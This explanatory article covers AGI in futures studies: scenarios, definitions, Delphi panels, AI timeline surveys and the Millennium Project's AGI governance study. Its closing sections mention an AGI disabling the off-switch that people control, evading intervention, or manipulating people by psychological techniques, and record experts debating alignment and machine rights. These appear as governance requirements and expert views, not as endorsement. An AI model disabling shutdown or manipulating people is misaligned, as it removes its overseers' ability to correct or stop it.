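# Artificial general intelligence in futures studies: scenarios, expert panels and the comparison with AI timeline forecasting

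## What futures studies is, and what it means by a scenario

Futures studies is a research field that explores how the future could unfold, so that people can prepare for it or try to change it. Governments and firms usually call its applied form foresight. One of its subjects is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Futures researchers have run expert panels on AGI and written scenarios about it, and some object to the idea itself. A largely separate community tries to estimate when AGI will arrive, and the two groups do not always mean the same things by the terms they share.

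### Why the plural

Kristóf (2024), in *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*, traces the field to American sociologists of the early twentieth century and says it became an academic discipline in the 1960s. Cold War planning shaped the field, and much of its early work aimed at scientific prediction. That ambition weakened in the 1970s, when scenario planning spread and the 1973 oil crisis cast doubt on conventional economic forecasts. The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel had already disagreed with it, arguing that nobody can know the future and that thinking about it is closer to an art than a science.

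The plural in the field's name reflects that dissent. In *What is Futures Studies?*, the World Futures Studies Federation, the field's main professional body, gives a standard definition of the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of the worldviews and myths that underlie them. The federation avoids the singular because "the future" implies that there is only one. It sees this implication as politically significant as well as conceptually limiting. People who believe that only one future is coming have little reason to argue over alternatives.

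Prediction is still part of the field, though. The federation's own account lists five traditions, one of which began in the United States and uses trend analysis and prediction. Futures researchers also don't necessarily accept that their work is less careful than a scientist's. Amara and Salancik, in *Forecasting*, wrote that the two differ in purpose, since a scientist sets out to test a model of the world, while a futures researcher wants a model good enough to base a choice on.

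### Possible, plausible, probable, preferable

Futures researchers classify ideas about the future by the kind of judgement they involve. In *The Futures Cone, use and history*, Voros (2017) draws these classes as a cone that widens with distance from the present. The classes are what might happen, what could happen, what is likely to happen and what should happen. The table illustrates them with invented statements about AGI.

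| Class | Test | A statement about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | It might happen, given knowledge that nobody has yet | "A new theory of how brains learn lets a small company build AGI on ordinary office computers." |
| Plausible | It could happen, given how people now think the world works | "A government takes control of the first company to build AGI." |
| Probable | It is likely to happen, usually because current trends point that way | "A company will build the first AGI, and not a university, because companies own the largest computers." |
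| Preferable | It ought to happen | "Nobody releases an AGI until an international body has tested it." |

Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. Preferable futures can fall into any of these classes, since people can want something likely or something outlandish. Voros adds an outer class, the preposterous, for ideas that some people refuse even to consider. He once included a class for the "predicted" future, the one that somebody claims will happen, but dropped it because it made people less open to the others.

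All of these classes are judgements that people make in the present, and they change. The usual example is the Moon landing, which began as preposterous and moved through most of the other classes before it happened. People disagree about which class AGI belongs in now. Someone who thinks AGI needs a scientific discovery that nobody has made should call it possible, while someone who thinks larger versions of present systems will be enough should call it at least plausible, and perhaps probable. Writing scenarios will not settle this disagreement, because it is about how AI works.

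### Forecast, scenario and vision

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely something is to happen. A scenario describes one way things could go. A vision describes a future that somebody wants, and usually raises the question of how to get there. In *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), Börjeson and colleagues made much the same division, based on whether the user of a study needs to know what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a particular target.

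In practice, futurists use these terms more loosely. Börjeson and colleagues count predictive studies as scenarios because many practitioners do, though they concede that the method's pioneers would have objected. *The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) uses "forecasting" for the whole stage of a project that produces scenarios, and "visioning" for the next stage, in which people choose a preferred future. The narrower senses are more useful for comparing futures studies with AI forecasting, because AI forecasters generally use "forecast" to mean a date or a probability.

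People have complained since the 1960s that nobody agrees on what a scenario is. To check this, Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, searched the literature for phrases such as "a scenario is". They found 405 passages, kept the 77 that were definitions, and counted the words in them. The definitions overlapped heavily. In the composite definition they drew from the count, a scenario is a plausible, internally consistent story or description of the future that deals with outside forces its users do not control. It belongs to a set of scenarios that differ in some way that matters. Spaniol and Rowland turned these properties into a list of questions for telling scenarios from things that resemble them.

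The property of AGI scenarios that readers most often overlook is probably that they belong to a set. A single story about AGI in 2035 reads as a prediction whatever its author intended, but four incompatible stories cannot all be predictions. Readers can also easily mistake plausibility for a weaker form of probability. Scenario writers ask whether each step in a story could cause the next, but generally don't ask how often such chains of events come true.

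Leaving out probabilities is a strong custom in futures studies, but the word "scenario" does not require it. Spaniol and Rowland drew mainly on one school, intuitive logics, which developed at the oil company Shell and treats plausibility as its measure of rigour. Another school works from probable futures, and the French school, *la prospective*, works from preferred ones. Some recent work on AI deliberately combines scenario and forecast. *AI 2027* is written as a scenario but intended largely as a forecast. It presents its dated storyline as a best guess, though the story branches into two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown".

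The word "scenario" came from the theatre by way of Hollywood. Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, adopted it for his stories about nuclear war, reportedly because it emphasised making up a story over forecasting.

If "By 2035, AGI does most office work" is a forecast, the forecaster should be able to say how confident she is, perhaps 40 percent, and in 2035 other people can check whether it came true. One wrong forecast at 40 percent proves little, but a long run of forecasts would show whether her percentages are reliable.

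As a scenario, the same sentence might open one of four stories, alongside one in which AI progress stalls and another in which governments forbid the technology. The writer need not believe it. A scenario can be criticized for inconsistency, for example if income tax revenue stays the same after most office workers lose their salaries, but not for describing something that won't happen. It is useful if a finance ministry reads it and discovers that the ministry has no plan for that situation.

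Read as a vision, the sentence expresses somebody's wish for machines to take over office work, presumably so that people can spend their time on something better. People would then debate whether this is worth wanting, who would pay the former office workers, and what would have to happen before 2035. Someone could think the vision is excellent and still consider the forecast very unlikely to come true.

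### What counts as AGI

The sentence about office work also does not define AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of existing work for RAND with no new data, lists eight definitions in use. Language models drafted most of the review, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. Four families of definition matter most for what follows.

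Economic definitions of AGI are based on the work a system can do. OpenAI's charter, for example, refers to "most economically valuable work", done at or above human level. This is something measurable, but the definition does not specify which tasks count or how many make up "most". *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that the AI companies' definitions also leave unclear whether the human in the comparison is the best person at each task, a person picked at random, or an average over everybody.

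Surveys of AI researchers usually ask about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), but the term has had two quite different definitions. An early survey by Müller and Bostrom defined it as a system that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The later surveys by Katja Grace and colleagues define it as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A system could meet the first definition years before the second, so dates from different HLMI surveys are directly comparable only if the surveys define the term the same way.

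Definitions based on autonomy require a system to set itself complex goals and pursue them in many domains without human direction. Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* framework tracks autonomy alongside performance. The distinction matters in practice because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, a system might do most economic tasks well without independently pursuing goals, which is the behavior that worries safety researchers.

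The last family defines AI by its effects rather than its abilities. Holden Karnofsky, who coined this usage in 2016, called AI "transformative" if it changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Forecasters often translate this into a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. This family overlaps with the economic one. Ben Mann, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, prefers "transformative AI" to AGI, but his test is whether AI can pass what he calls an economic Turing test for half of all jobs, weighted by money. *Pathways to AGI* observes that this test again depends on economically valuable work.

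Futures researchers often use a simpler scale. The Millennium Project's *AGI Background* (2024) distinguishes narrow AI, which handles specific tasks, from general AI and from superintelligence, which would far exceed human ability. This scale is easy to explain to a parliament, but it provides no way to tell whether a system has reached general AI.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, shows how much the choice of definition matters. He took the claim that current systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against several families of definition. The claim held under a definition based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on a full psychological profile or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and it could not be settled under the economic definition without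 evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring himself and used evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the particular verdicts may not hold for newer systems, but the disagreement between the definitions does not depend on those verdicts.

AI has advanced since that evidence was gathered. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, which it described as "instrumental in creating itself". Systems in late 2026 are at least as capable as these two models.

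### Capability, deployment and social change

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still misunderstand each other about dates, because "AGI arrives" may refer to any of three events that Sarma and colleagues distinguish. A *capability exists* from the moment some system first has it, probably inside the company that built it and perhaps without outsiders knowing. *Deployment* comes when people build the capability into products and working routines that many others use. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects appear on a large scale in productivity, employment, national security or relations between states.

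AI researchers typically forecast when a capability will arrive, while economists forecast when it will transform the economy. The RAND review gives the example of a researcher who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both could be right despite the fifteen-year gap. A laboratory could build AGI in 2030, law and caution could keep it in-house for a few years, and firms could then take a decade to reorganise around it, so that employment starts to shift in 2045. To find out whether the two disagree, someone would have to ask the researcher when employment will change, or the economist when AGI will be built.

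People disagree about how long the gaps last. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into productivity gains across whole sectors, which suggests long gaps. AI's gaps might be shorter, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment. But the ChatGPT figure shows how fast people can start using software, and the delay in the factories came after they had begun to adopt electricity. AI could therefore be adopted quickly and still take a long time to affect the economy.

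A definition can also be tied to one stage without anybody noticing. Transformative AI belongs to the last stage, because AI doesn't count as transformative until the world has changed, and HLMI belongs to the first. Specifying the stage removes only part of the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions about timelines. The stages also matter for when governments act. A dangerous capability can do harm before most people have access to it, so safety rules have to be timed to capability, whereas education and labour policy can wait for signs of economic change.

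### Who studies the question

Academic futurists publish in journals such as *Futures*, which dates from 1968, and meet through the World Futures Studies Federation, which was founded in 1973 and has members in more than 60 countries. Kristóf names AGI among the subjects he expects futurists to take up next. AGI is already a major subject for the Millennium Project, a global network of futures researchers that began work in 1996. It argued in a submission to the United Nations that research and innovation policy should consider a range of possible dates for advanced AI.

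Consulting institutes help organisations use foresight. In *Navigating the AGI Discourse in Foresight*, one of them, the Copenhagen Institute for Futures Studies, describes AGI as among the most polarising topics in the profession and worries about how to stretch clients' imaginations while staying relevant to their business. Government foresight units, such as Policy Horizons Canada and Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures, do similar work for ministries. Policy institutes advise governments from outside. Of these, RAND, where Kahn wrote his scenarios, has the longest connection to the field.

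The AI forecasting community includes METR; Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI; and Metaculus, a platform that collects and scores predictions from many people. Its members mostly publish on blogs, discussion forums and prediction platforms. Sarma and colleagues found little of this literature in indexed academic journals, so a futurist who reads the journal *Futures* can easily miss it.

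## Machine intelligence in futures research, 1964 to 2011

Futures researchers were forecasting intelligent machines long before the AI forecasting community existed. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer described a RAND experiment in which they asked experts about the next fifty years. One question was when a machine would score above 150 on a standard IQ test, and the median answer was 1990. The study was the first large use of the Delphi method, which futures researchers still use for questions about AGI.

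### How the Delphi method works

Delphi replaces a committee meeting with a series of questionnaires. In a meeting, people tend to defer to a good speaker, an eminent colleague or the majority, and they dislike retracting what they have said in public. In a Delphi study, they answer separately and anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Some later versions, such as the Millennium Project's online Real-Time Delphi, drop the separate rounds.

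Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Half of the respondents were RAND staff or consultants. The few Europeans included Bertrand de Jouvenel, who doubted that anyone could know the future. The six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Between June 1963 and January 1964, each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart, and returned an average of 14.5 responses per round.

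In the first round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to list inventions that the world urgently needed and that seemed feasible within fifty years. They trimmed the answers to 49 items. In the second round, each panelist estimated how likely each item was to happen in various periods. From these estimates, Gordon and Helmer worked out the year by which that panelist gave the item a 50 percent chance. For example, for the widespread use of drugs to control personality, the median of these years was 2050, and the lower quartile, which separates the earliest quarter of the answers from the rest, was 1984.

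The panel disagreed, so in the third round Gordon and Helmer clarified the wording and asked anyone with an unusually early or late date to explain it. The median moved to 2000. In the last round they passed on the dissenters' reasons for expecting a long wait: research had barely begun, and the public would resist. These reasons apparently did not persuade the panel, because the median moved again, to 1983, with quartiles of 1980 and 2000.

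Answers to most of the repeated questions converged in this way. The typical gap between the quartiles shrank to about five-eighths of its original width. Gordon and Helmer did not attribute all of this to the exchange of reasons, because they had also reworded questions and some panelists had dropped out or joined late. Convergence also does not show that the forecasts were accurate, since a panel can agree on the wrong date.

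They found that uncertainty grew with distance in a fairly regular way. If the median date for an event was *x* years ahead, the quartiles fell on average at about ⅔*x* and 1⅔*x* years ahead. For an event that the panel expected in 2000, the quartiles would be roughly 1988 and 2024. Three of the panels also gave dates by which they were 90 percent confident an event would happen, and these were typically 1.8 times as far away as the 50 percent dates. A panel that gave an event even odds of happening by 1990 would therefore typically have put its 90 percent date at about 2011.

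### What the automation panel expected

Before settling on the IQ question, Gordon and Helmer asked the automation panel about computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, which is closer to what people now call superintelligence. The upper quartile of the answers was "never". They replaced it with a question about a machine that "comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150", and the median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. For the last round they explained that "comprehends" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000.

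Gordon and Helmer got agreement largely by substituting a narrower question, so the agreement does not show that the panel expected superintelligence by 1990. The science panel also considered the original question, agreed early on that the development it described was decades away if it ever happened, and did not discuss it further. That development is therefore not among the breakthroughs in the published chart.

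The table compares some of the automation panel's forecasts with what happened. Gordon and Helmer listed items in order of median date but did not print every date as a number, so some entries give the dates of the nearest items on either side.

| Development | Median date (quartiles) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Automation of office work and services displaces a quarter of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Did not happen; American office employment kept growing |
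| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Free online translation began in the late 1990s, and became reliably grammatical from about 2016 |
| A machine scores above 150 on IQ tests | 1990 (1984–2000) | Widely available AI models could read such questions, including diagrams, from about 2023 |
| Automated highways and car autopilots | Between 1990 and 2010 | Driverless taxis opened to the public in Phoenix in 2020; automated highways do not exist |
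| A direct link between brain and computer extends human intelligence | 2010 (1985–2600) | Since the 2000s, implants have let some paralysed people control computers, but they do not extend intelligence |
| International agreements guarantee everyone an economic minimum | 2024 (2018–2100) | Has not happened |

It is harder to say when a machine first scored 150 than when one could first take the test, because IQ tests are scaled for people and an AI model may have seen the same or similar questions in training. But no machine in 1990 or 2000 could have taken a general IQ test, so even the panel's more cautious members were mostly too early.

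RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020), is more favorable. Bauman counts automatic translators among the successes and notes that robotics has eliminated some jobs. Both statements are true, but she considers mainly whether the predicted developments happened, and a planner in 1964 would also have wanted to know when. "Some jobs" is also a much weaker claim than a quarter of the workforce by the 1970s.

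Almost everyone on the automation panel thought unemployment would be a very serious problem. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought that suitable measures could prevent severe disruption. The panelists proposed ten such measures and rated them:

| Measure | Effectiveness | Desirability | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create new types of employment | Moderate to high | High | Moderate to high |
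| Retrain people who lose jobs to automation | Moderate | Moderate to high | High |
| All-out vocational training | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Education for better use of leisure | Minor to moderate | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Massive aid to underdeveloped regions, including parts of the United States | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Two years of compulsory education after high school | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
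| Shorten the working week by 20 percent | Minor to moderate | Neutral to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Massive public works programmes | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| Lower the retirement age by five years | Minor to moderate | Neutral | Moderate |
| Protect household and service jobs from automation by law | Nil to minor | Negative | Minor |

The top measure describes the outcome everybody wanted rather than a way to achieve it. The panel thought a shorter week fairly likely, but the standard American working week is still forty hours. The disagreement about upheaval was never settled, because the automation expected to cause it did not arrive when predicted.

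Gordon and Helmer had not anticipated the idea of upheaval, but they took it seriously. They warned that an automated economy might need only its most able people, leaving much of the population without suitable work amid plenty. Earning a living could then become a privilege. Society might have to protect some services from automation and give them social status, although the panel had rated protecting jobs from automation the worst of the ten measures.

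### Objections to Delphi

Gordon and Helmer criticised their own experiment. Many questions were ambiguous, some panelists answered outside their expertise, and the rounds were too far apart. They had also summarised opinion with medians, which risked ignoring an unusual forecaster who might be right. They thought they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons and let the other panelists criticise those reasons.

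One panelist objected that publishing a forecast may change whether it comes true. In reply, Gordon and Helmer let *f(x)* be the probability that an event will happen if forecasters announce its probability as *x*. If the announcement makes no difference, *f(x)* is the same for every *x*. If the forecast is self-fulfilling, *f* rises with *x*, and if it is self-defeating, *f* falls. A forecast is consistent when *f(x) = x*, and at least one consistent forecast exists as long as *f* has no sudden jumps.

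Suppose that announcing a 90 percent chance of mass unemployment would alarm governments into action and reduce the real chance to 30 percent, while announcing 10 percent would reassure them and leave it at 70 percent. If the real chance changes linearly between these points, announcing 50 percent would be correct. It is therefore logically possible to forecast an event that the forecast itself influences, but in practice the forecaster would have to know how governments respond to forecasts.

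A harsher critique came from inside RAND ten years later. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) looked at about 150 Delphi studies and judged the method by professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He argued that researchers chose "experts" unsystematically, and that their answers were often indistinguishable from those of laypeople. He also argued that vague questions produced ambiguous results and that panelists made snap judgements on complicated subjects. He described the agreement as "manipulated group suggestion rather than real consensus". His most damaging criticism was that researchers rarely checked the answers against anything outside the panel. He recommended that governments and companies stop using Delphi until somebody had validated it.

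Sackman's point about group suggestion is hard to dismiss, since Gordon and Helmer had conceded that showing people the group's answers puts mild social pressure on them. But Sackman acknowledged that he had not surveyed all the applications of Delphi or proved that most of its results were unreliable. He also did not systematically compare Delphi with other forecasting methods. This leaves a gap in his argument, because Gordon and Helmer had defended Delphi as an improvement on casual guesses, which have most of the same faults.

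Defenders of the method, including Peter Goldschmidt in 1975, replied that Sackman was blaming Delphi for badly run studies. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, defended long-range forecasts in general, without mentioning Sackman. He argued that planners who reject forecasts still rely on their own unstated ones, and that even a slight improvement on those may be worth having. A forecast can also be useful by showing which uncertainties nobody can yet remove.

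Helmer also had some evidence. Researchers at the Institute for the Future, which he had helped to found, had checked earlier Delphi forecasts and found that about 60 percent of the events given a 60 percent probability of happening by the time of the check had happened. This tested calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events occur, and was the kind of outside check Sackman wanted. However, it covered only a few years, and events due that soon are usually much easier to forecast than a machine due in 1990.

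### How "The Year 2000" fared

In *The Year 2000* (1967), the best-known futures book of the period, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, examined an assessment of this list by Richard Albright, who had asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale from a remarkable success to a baffling failure. The experts judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate. Pervasive business use of computers was one of the most accurate forecasts, and human hibernation was among the least accurate.

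Whether 45 percent is good depends on how confident Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates, which is ambiguous. Muehlhauser looked for their meaning in a second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, for which they suggested even odds "give or take a factor of five", or probabilities between about 17 and 83 percent. If they considered everything on the first list more likely than everything on the second, they must have given each of the hundred items a probability above 83 percent, which would make them extremely overconfident.

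This verdict needs caution because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to judge the same list, so there is no baseline, and some of the items were too vague to score. Kahn and Wiener also denied that they were predicting any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this denial applies to their broad scenarios, and that the numbered list can fairly be judged as predictions.

Kahn and Wiener's main scenarios were "surprise-free projections", which continued existing trends without any great shock. The two pointed out that such a projection could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have a probability of less than one in a hundred, so its failure to come true would be little evidence of poor quality. This reasoning does not apply to the book's numbered list or to its expectation that by 2000 computers would match or surpass some of people's most humanlike intellectual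 abilities. A computer had beaten the world chess champion by then, which might fulfil the expectation, depending on how humanlike one considers chess.

### From intelligent products to the singularity

In the early 1970s AI researchers began to survey each other. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. According to Muehlhauser's (2016) review of past AI forecasts, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later than that. The median estimate therefore fell between 1992 and 2022. Respondents were not asked how confident they were, so the results don't separate firm predictions from guesses.

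Firschein, Fischler and colleagues (1973), in *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society*, brought the Delphi method to the same community. They considered machines still far from human thought, so they divided AI into areas and imagined products that progress in each might lead to. They asked AI experts when each product would exist as a prototype, when it would be on sale, and whether its uses were possible and desirable. Asking separately about the prototype and the commercial version improved on the RAND study, which sometimes asked for a single date for a gradual development. The four researchers presented the subject to engineers in *IEEE Spectrum* (1974) under the title "Intelligent machines are on the way".

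Most AI researchers were by then losing interest in predicting when human-level AI would arrive. Muehlhauser concludes that enthusiasm peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility after that. The excitement of the early 1980s was mainly about expert systems, programs that applied specialist knowledge to narrow problems such as configuring computer orders. Muehlhauser knew of no expert survey on the timing of human-level AI between 1972 and 2005.

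In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a sufficiently good machine could design a better one, leading to an "explosion" in which machines took over the problems of science. In his later account, engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spend more to reach that of a human baby, and a little more to reach that of a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it about its own workings and ask it to design a larger and cheaper successor. In 1962 Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years.

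*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) sets out a series of milestones rather than a single arrival. Solomonoff estimated that self-improving AI would come between 1991 and 2045, after a general theory of machine problem-solving. In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which superhuman intelligence makes the future impossible to foresee. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later predicted it for 2045. The idea is awkward for futures researchers because it implies that nobody can describe what follows the singularity.

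By this time a small group of people was making a large share of the forecasts. About 70 percent of the individual AI forecasts in one collection that Muehlhauser examined came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. Agreement among these forecasts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many forecasters knew each other and had presumably read the same things.

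Some academic futurists were more interested in law and culture than in dates. In 1988 Phil McNally and Sohail Inayatullah, who did futures research for Hawaii's courts, published a paper on the rights of robots in the journal *Futures*. Part of their job was to spot issues before judges had to deal with them. McNally and Inayatullah argued that robots might eventually gain rights, since societies had repeatedly extended rights to groups they once excluded, and also drew on non-Western traditions that divide the living from the nonliving less sharply. They reported that the topic met with disbelief in government and hostility from many futurists, who worried that robots would take people's jobs or encourage a view of the brain as just another computer.

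### The 2009 survey of AGI researchers

Forecasting returned to the futures journals in 2011, when *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* published a survey by Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel. They had questioned 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. They asked when AI would reach four milestones, rather than asking for one date for human-level AI: passing the Turing test (convincing a judge in conversation that it is human), doing the work of a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing human ability. Respondents gave dates for several levels of confidence and considered whether a large increase in funding would make the milestones arrive sooner. They also answered questions about technical approaches and about the risks if different kinds of organisation built the first AGI.

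Most respondents expected human-level AI within a few decades, and the median date for a 50% chance of AI passing the Turing test was about 2040. They disagreed strongly about timing and even about the order of the milestones, with some expecting Nobel-quality science before a successful Turing test. This suggests that even specialists did not use "human-level" to mean a single threshold. Respondents also doubted that massive funding would help much, particularly if it went to only a few approaches.

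The sample is the survey's main weakness. People who attend an AGI conference usually already believe AGI is worth working on, and Ben Goertzel was a leading figure behind the conference series. Twenty-one enthusiasts cannot represent AI researchers in general, and later surveys have reached far larger samples. Still, Baum and his colleagues asked people who had thought about the question, and the range of answers is informative even if the median is not. AI models conversed fluently while they still made mistakes in school arithmetic, an order few people would have predicted in 1964.

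### AGI's place in the field

These studies span almost fifty years, but AGI was rarely a central subject of futures research during that time. Kristóf's 2024 history of the field lists AGI first among topics for future research but doesn't mention it in the sections on the past. Those sections cover RAND, the environmental modelling of *The Limits to Growth*, corporate strategy and a long series of theoretical schools, with a brief mention of Kurzweil's ideas about information technology and society. One selective history cannot prove that futurists neglected AGI, and Kristóf was more concerned with theories and institutions than with topics. But he gave environmental limits a prominent place, so he could have done the same for another topic.

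Kristóf also uses "AGI" more loosely than AI forecasters do. He writes that AGI is already influencing life in the twenty-first century, and that "current AGI techniques" can produce good short-term predictions but misleading long-term ones. He is presumably referring to machine learning in general. Because AGI in this sense already exists, a futurist who uses the word this way and a forecaster who gives AGI even odds of arriving by 2040 could easily misunderstand each other.

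## The Millennium Project's study of the transition to AGI

The Millennium Project is the main exception to this neglect. From 2023 it asked AI leaders what they expected of AGI, asked a wider group what rules governments should make for it, and had five people write scenarios of what might follow by 2035. The Millennium Project (2026) published the whole study in August 2026. It is the largest study of AGI from within futures research. Theodore Gordon, who ran RAND's 1964 forecasting work with Olaf Helmer, co-founded the Millennium Project and served on its AGI team.

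Jerome Glenn, the project's chief executive, led the work. His team defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously to solve novel problems about as well as people or better. This is narrower than most definitions, because it excludes a system that could do every office job but could not edit its own code. The team used "artificial superintelligence" for an AGI that has become independent of people and pursues its own purposes.

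### What 55 AI leaders disagreed about

Glenn's team began with 22 questions about how AGI might emerge, what values it should have, how governments could regulate it and how to enforce the rules. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) collects the views of 55 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

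Most of these were not interviews, although the project's publicity describes them all that way. In a progress report to its planning committee, The Millennium Project (2023) counted about 25 interviews and another 30 people whose views the team had "documented". Altman's answers, for example, came from YouTube and his company's blog. People also chose which questions to answer. Thirty-one appear under the question about the path to AGI, but only four under the question about where the best work on governance was being done, and one of those four named the interview itself. The result is a useful collection of opinions, but it is not a sound basis for calculating percentages.

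The experts disagreed about the path to AGI, partly on technical grounds. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought that a system good enough at predicting the next piece of text could surpass human intelligence. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, advised developers to abandon generative models. Hassabis thought AGI could be a few years away. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expected the missing ideas to take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the necessary scale.

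The experts disagreed more sharply about alignment, or getting an AI to pursue what people want. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had worked on the problem for ten years and given up. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, considered it solved in theory, because a chatbot can usually say what an ethical person would do. He thought the hard part was persuading the companies and governments that own AI to use it ethically. Yudkowsky, answering another question, took it for granted that a superintelligence would know what people want, but thought the entire difficulty was making it care. Russell disagreed with both. He considered complete alignment impossible but unnecessary, because an AI that remained unsure what people wanted would ask permission and let them switch it off.

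Opinions on regulation ranged from creating a global agency to having no regulation. Bengio wanted binding rules and new international institutions. David Kelley of the AGI Lab wanted to remove all regulation of AI. An anonymous member of the Russian Academy of Science thought serious global cooperation was impossible, and suspected that any global rules would protect whichever country was ahead. Many respondents mentioned the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model. Lambert Hogenhout, a data and technology official at the UN Secretariat, thought a similar agency could do some good, but that AI would be harder to oversee than nuclear technology. Nuclear weapons already existed when governments set up the atomic agency, they require rare materials, and there is a fairly clear line between a power station and a bomb.

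Some people agreed that controlling AGI worldwide would take force but drew opposite conclusions. A retired OECD specialist in existential risk argued that enforcing a treaty would ultimately require the right to invade a country that was endangering humanity. Goertzel thought global control would take extreme force, which he compared to *1984*, and saw this as a reason not to try.

The respondents also split over whether AGIs should have rights. Goertzel would grant rights to AGIs once they could voluntarily enter a social contract, but noted that AIs can copy themselves without limit and would soon outnumber human voters. He suggested that people vote on human issues and AIs on AI issues, with some joint procedure for other issues. Pedro Domingos, a machine learning researcher, called the idea ridiculous, because a machine can act as if it suffers without having any intelligence.

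### The Real-Time Delphi

For the second phase, Glenn's team turned these issues into proposals and asked a larger panel to rate them in a Real-Time Delphi, which uses a single online questionnaire instead of separate rounds. Participants rate proposals, give their reasons, read other people's comments, and can revise their answers as often as they like before the deadline. This is much faster than Gordon and Helmer's four rounds, which took more than half a year. The questionnaire was open from 15 November to 31 December 2023.

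However, someone who answers early and never returns misses most of the discussion. Gordon and Helmer could show how the median moved from round to round, but Glenn's team published only final ratings, so it is unclear whether the exchange of comments changed anybody's mind.

The Millennium Project usually gives the size of its panel as 335 people from 65 countries, but the number who rated the proposals was about a third smaller. The project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports that 338 people signed in and that 113 of them only read the proposals. That leaves 225, the figure also given in Di Berardo's *Insights on AGI at the XVI HSE International Academic Conference* (2026). The 2024 report also gives the number who answered as 229, without explaining the difference.

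The participants scored each proposed requirement out of 10, and the team ranked the requirements by the share of people who gave a 9 or 10. These are the five highest and five lowest.

| Requirement | Share giving 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| An AGI cannot disable the off-switch that people control, or another AGI's, or prevent people from intervening | 75% |
| An AGI must identify itself as AI, never as a person | 74% |
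| Unauthorised people or machines cannot operate or change an AGI | 73% |
| People and automatic systems can turn off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| An AGI may not manipulate people by subliminal or psychological techniques | 68% |
| Users keep a log of what the AGI does, like a flight recorder | 33% |
| Every AGI contains UN governance software, which updates like an antivirus program | 33% |
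| Software inside each AGI connects it to governance systems for continuous auditing | 29% |
| An AGI has a rich capacity for self-reflection and compassion | 29% |
| The UN agency learns from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | 28% |

The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* gives the number of requirements as 40, while its *Future AI* (2026) gives 41. The correct number is 41, because the questionnaire had six lists of seven lines and one of those 42 lines was "Others". The 40 is presumably rounded. Some of the requirements overlap, though. For example, four concern switching an AGI off.

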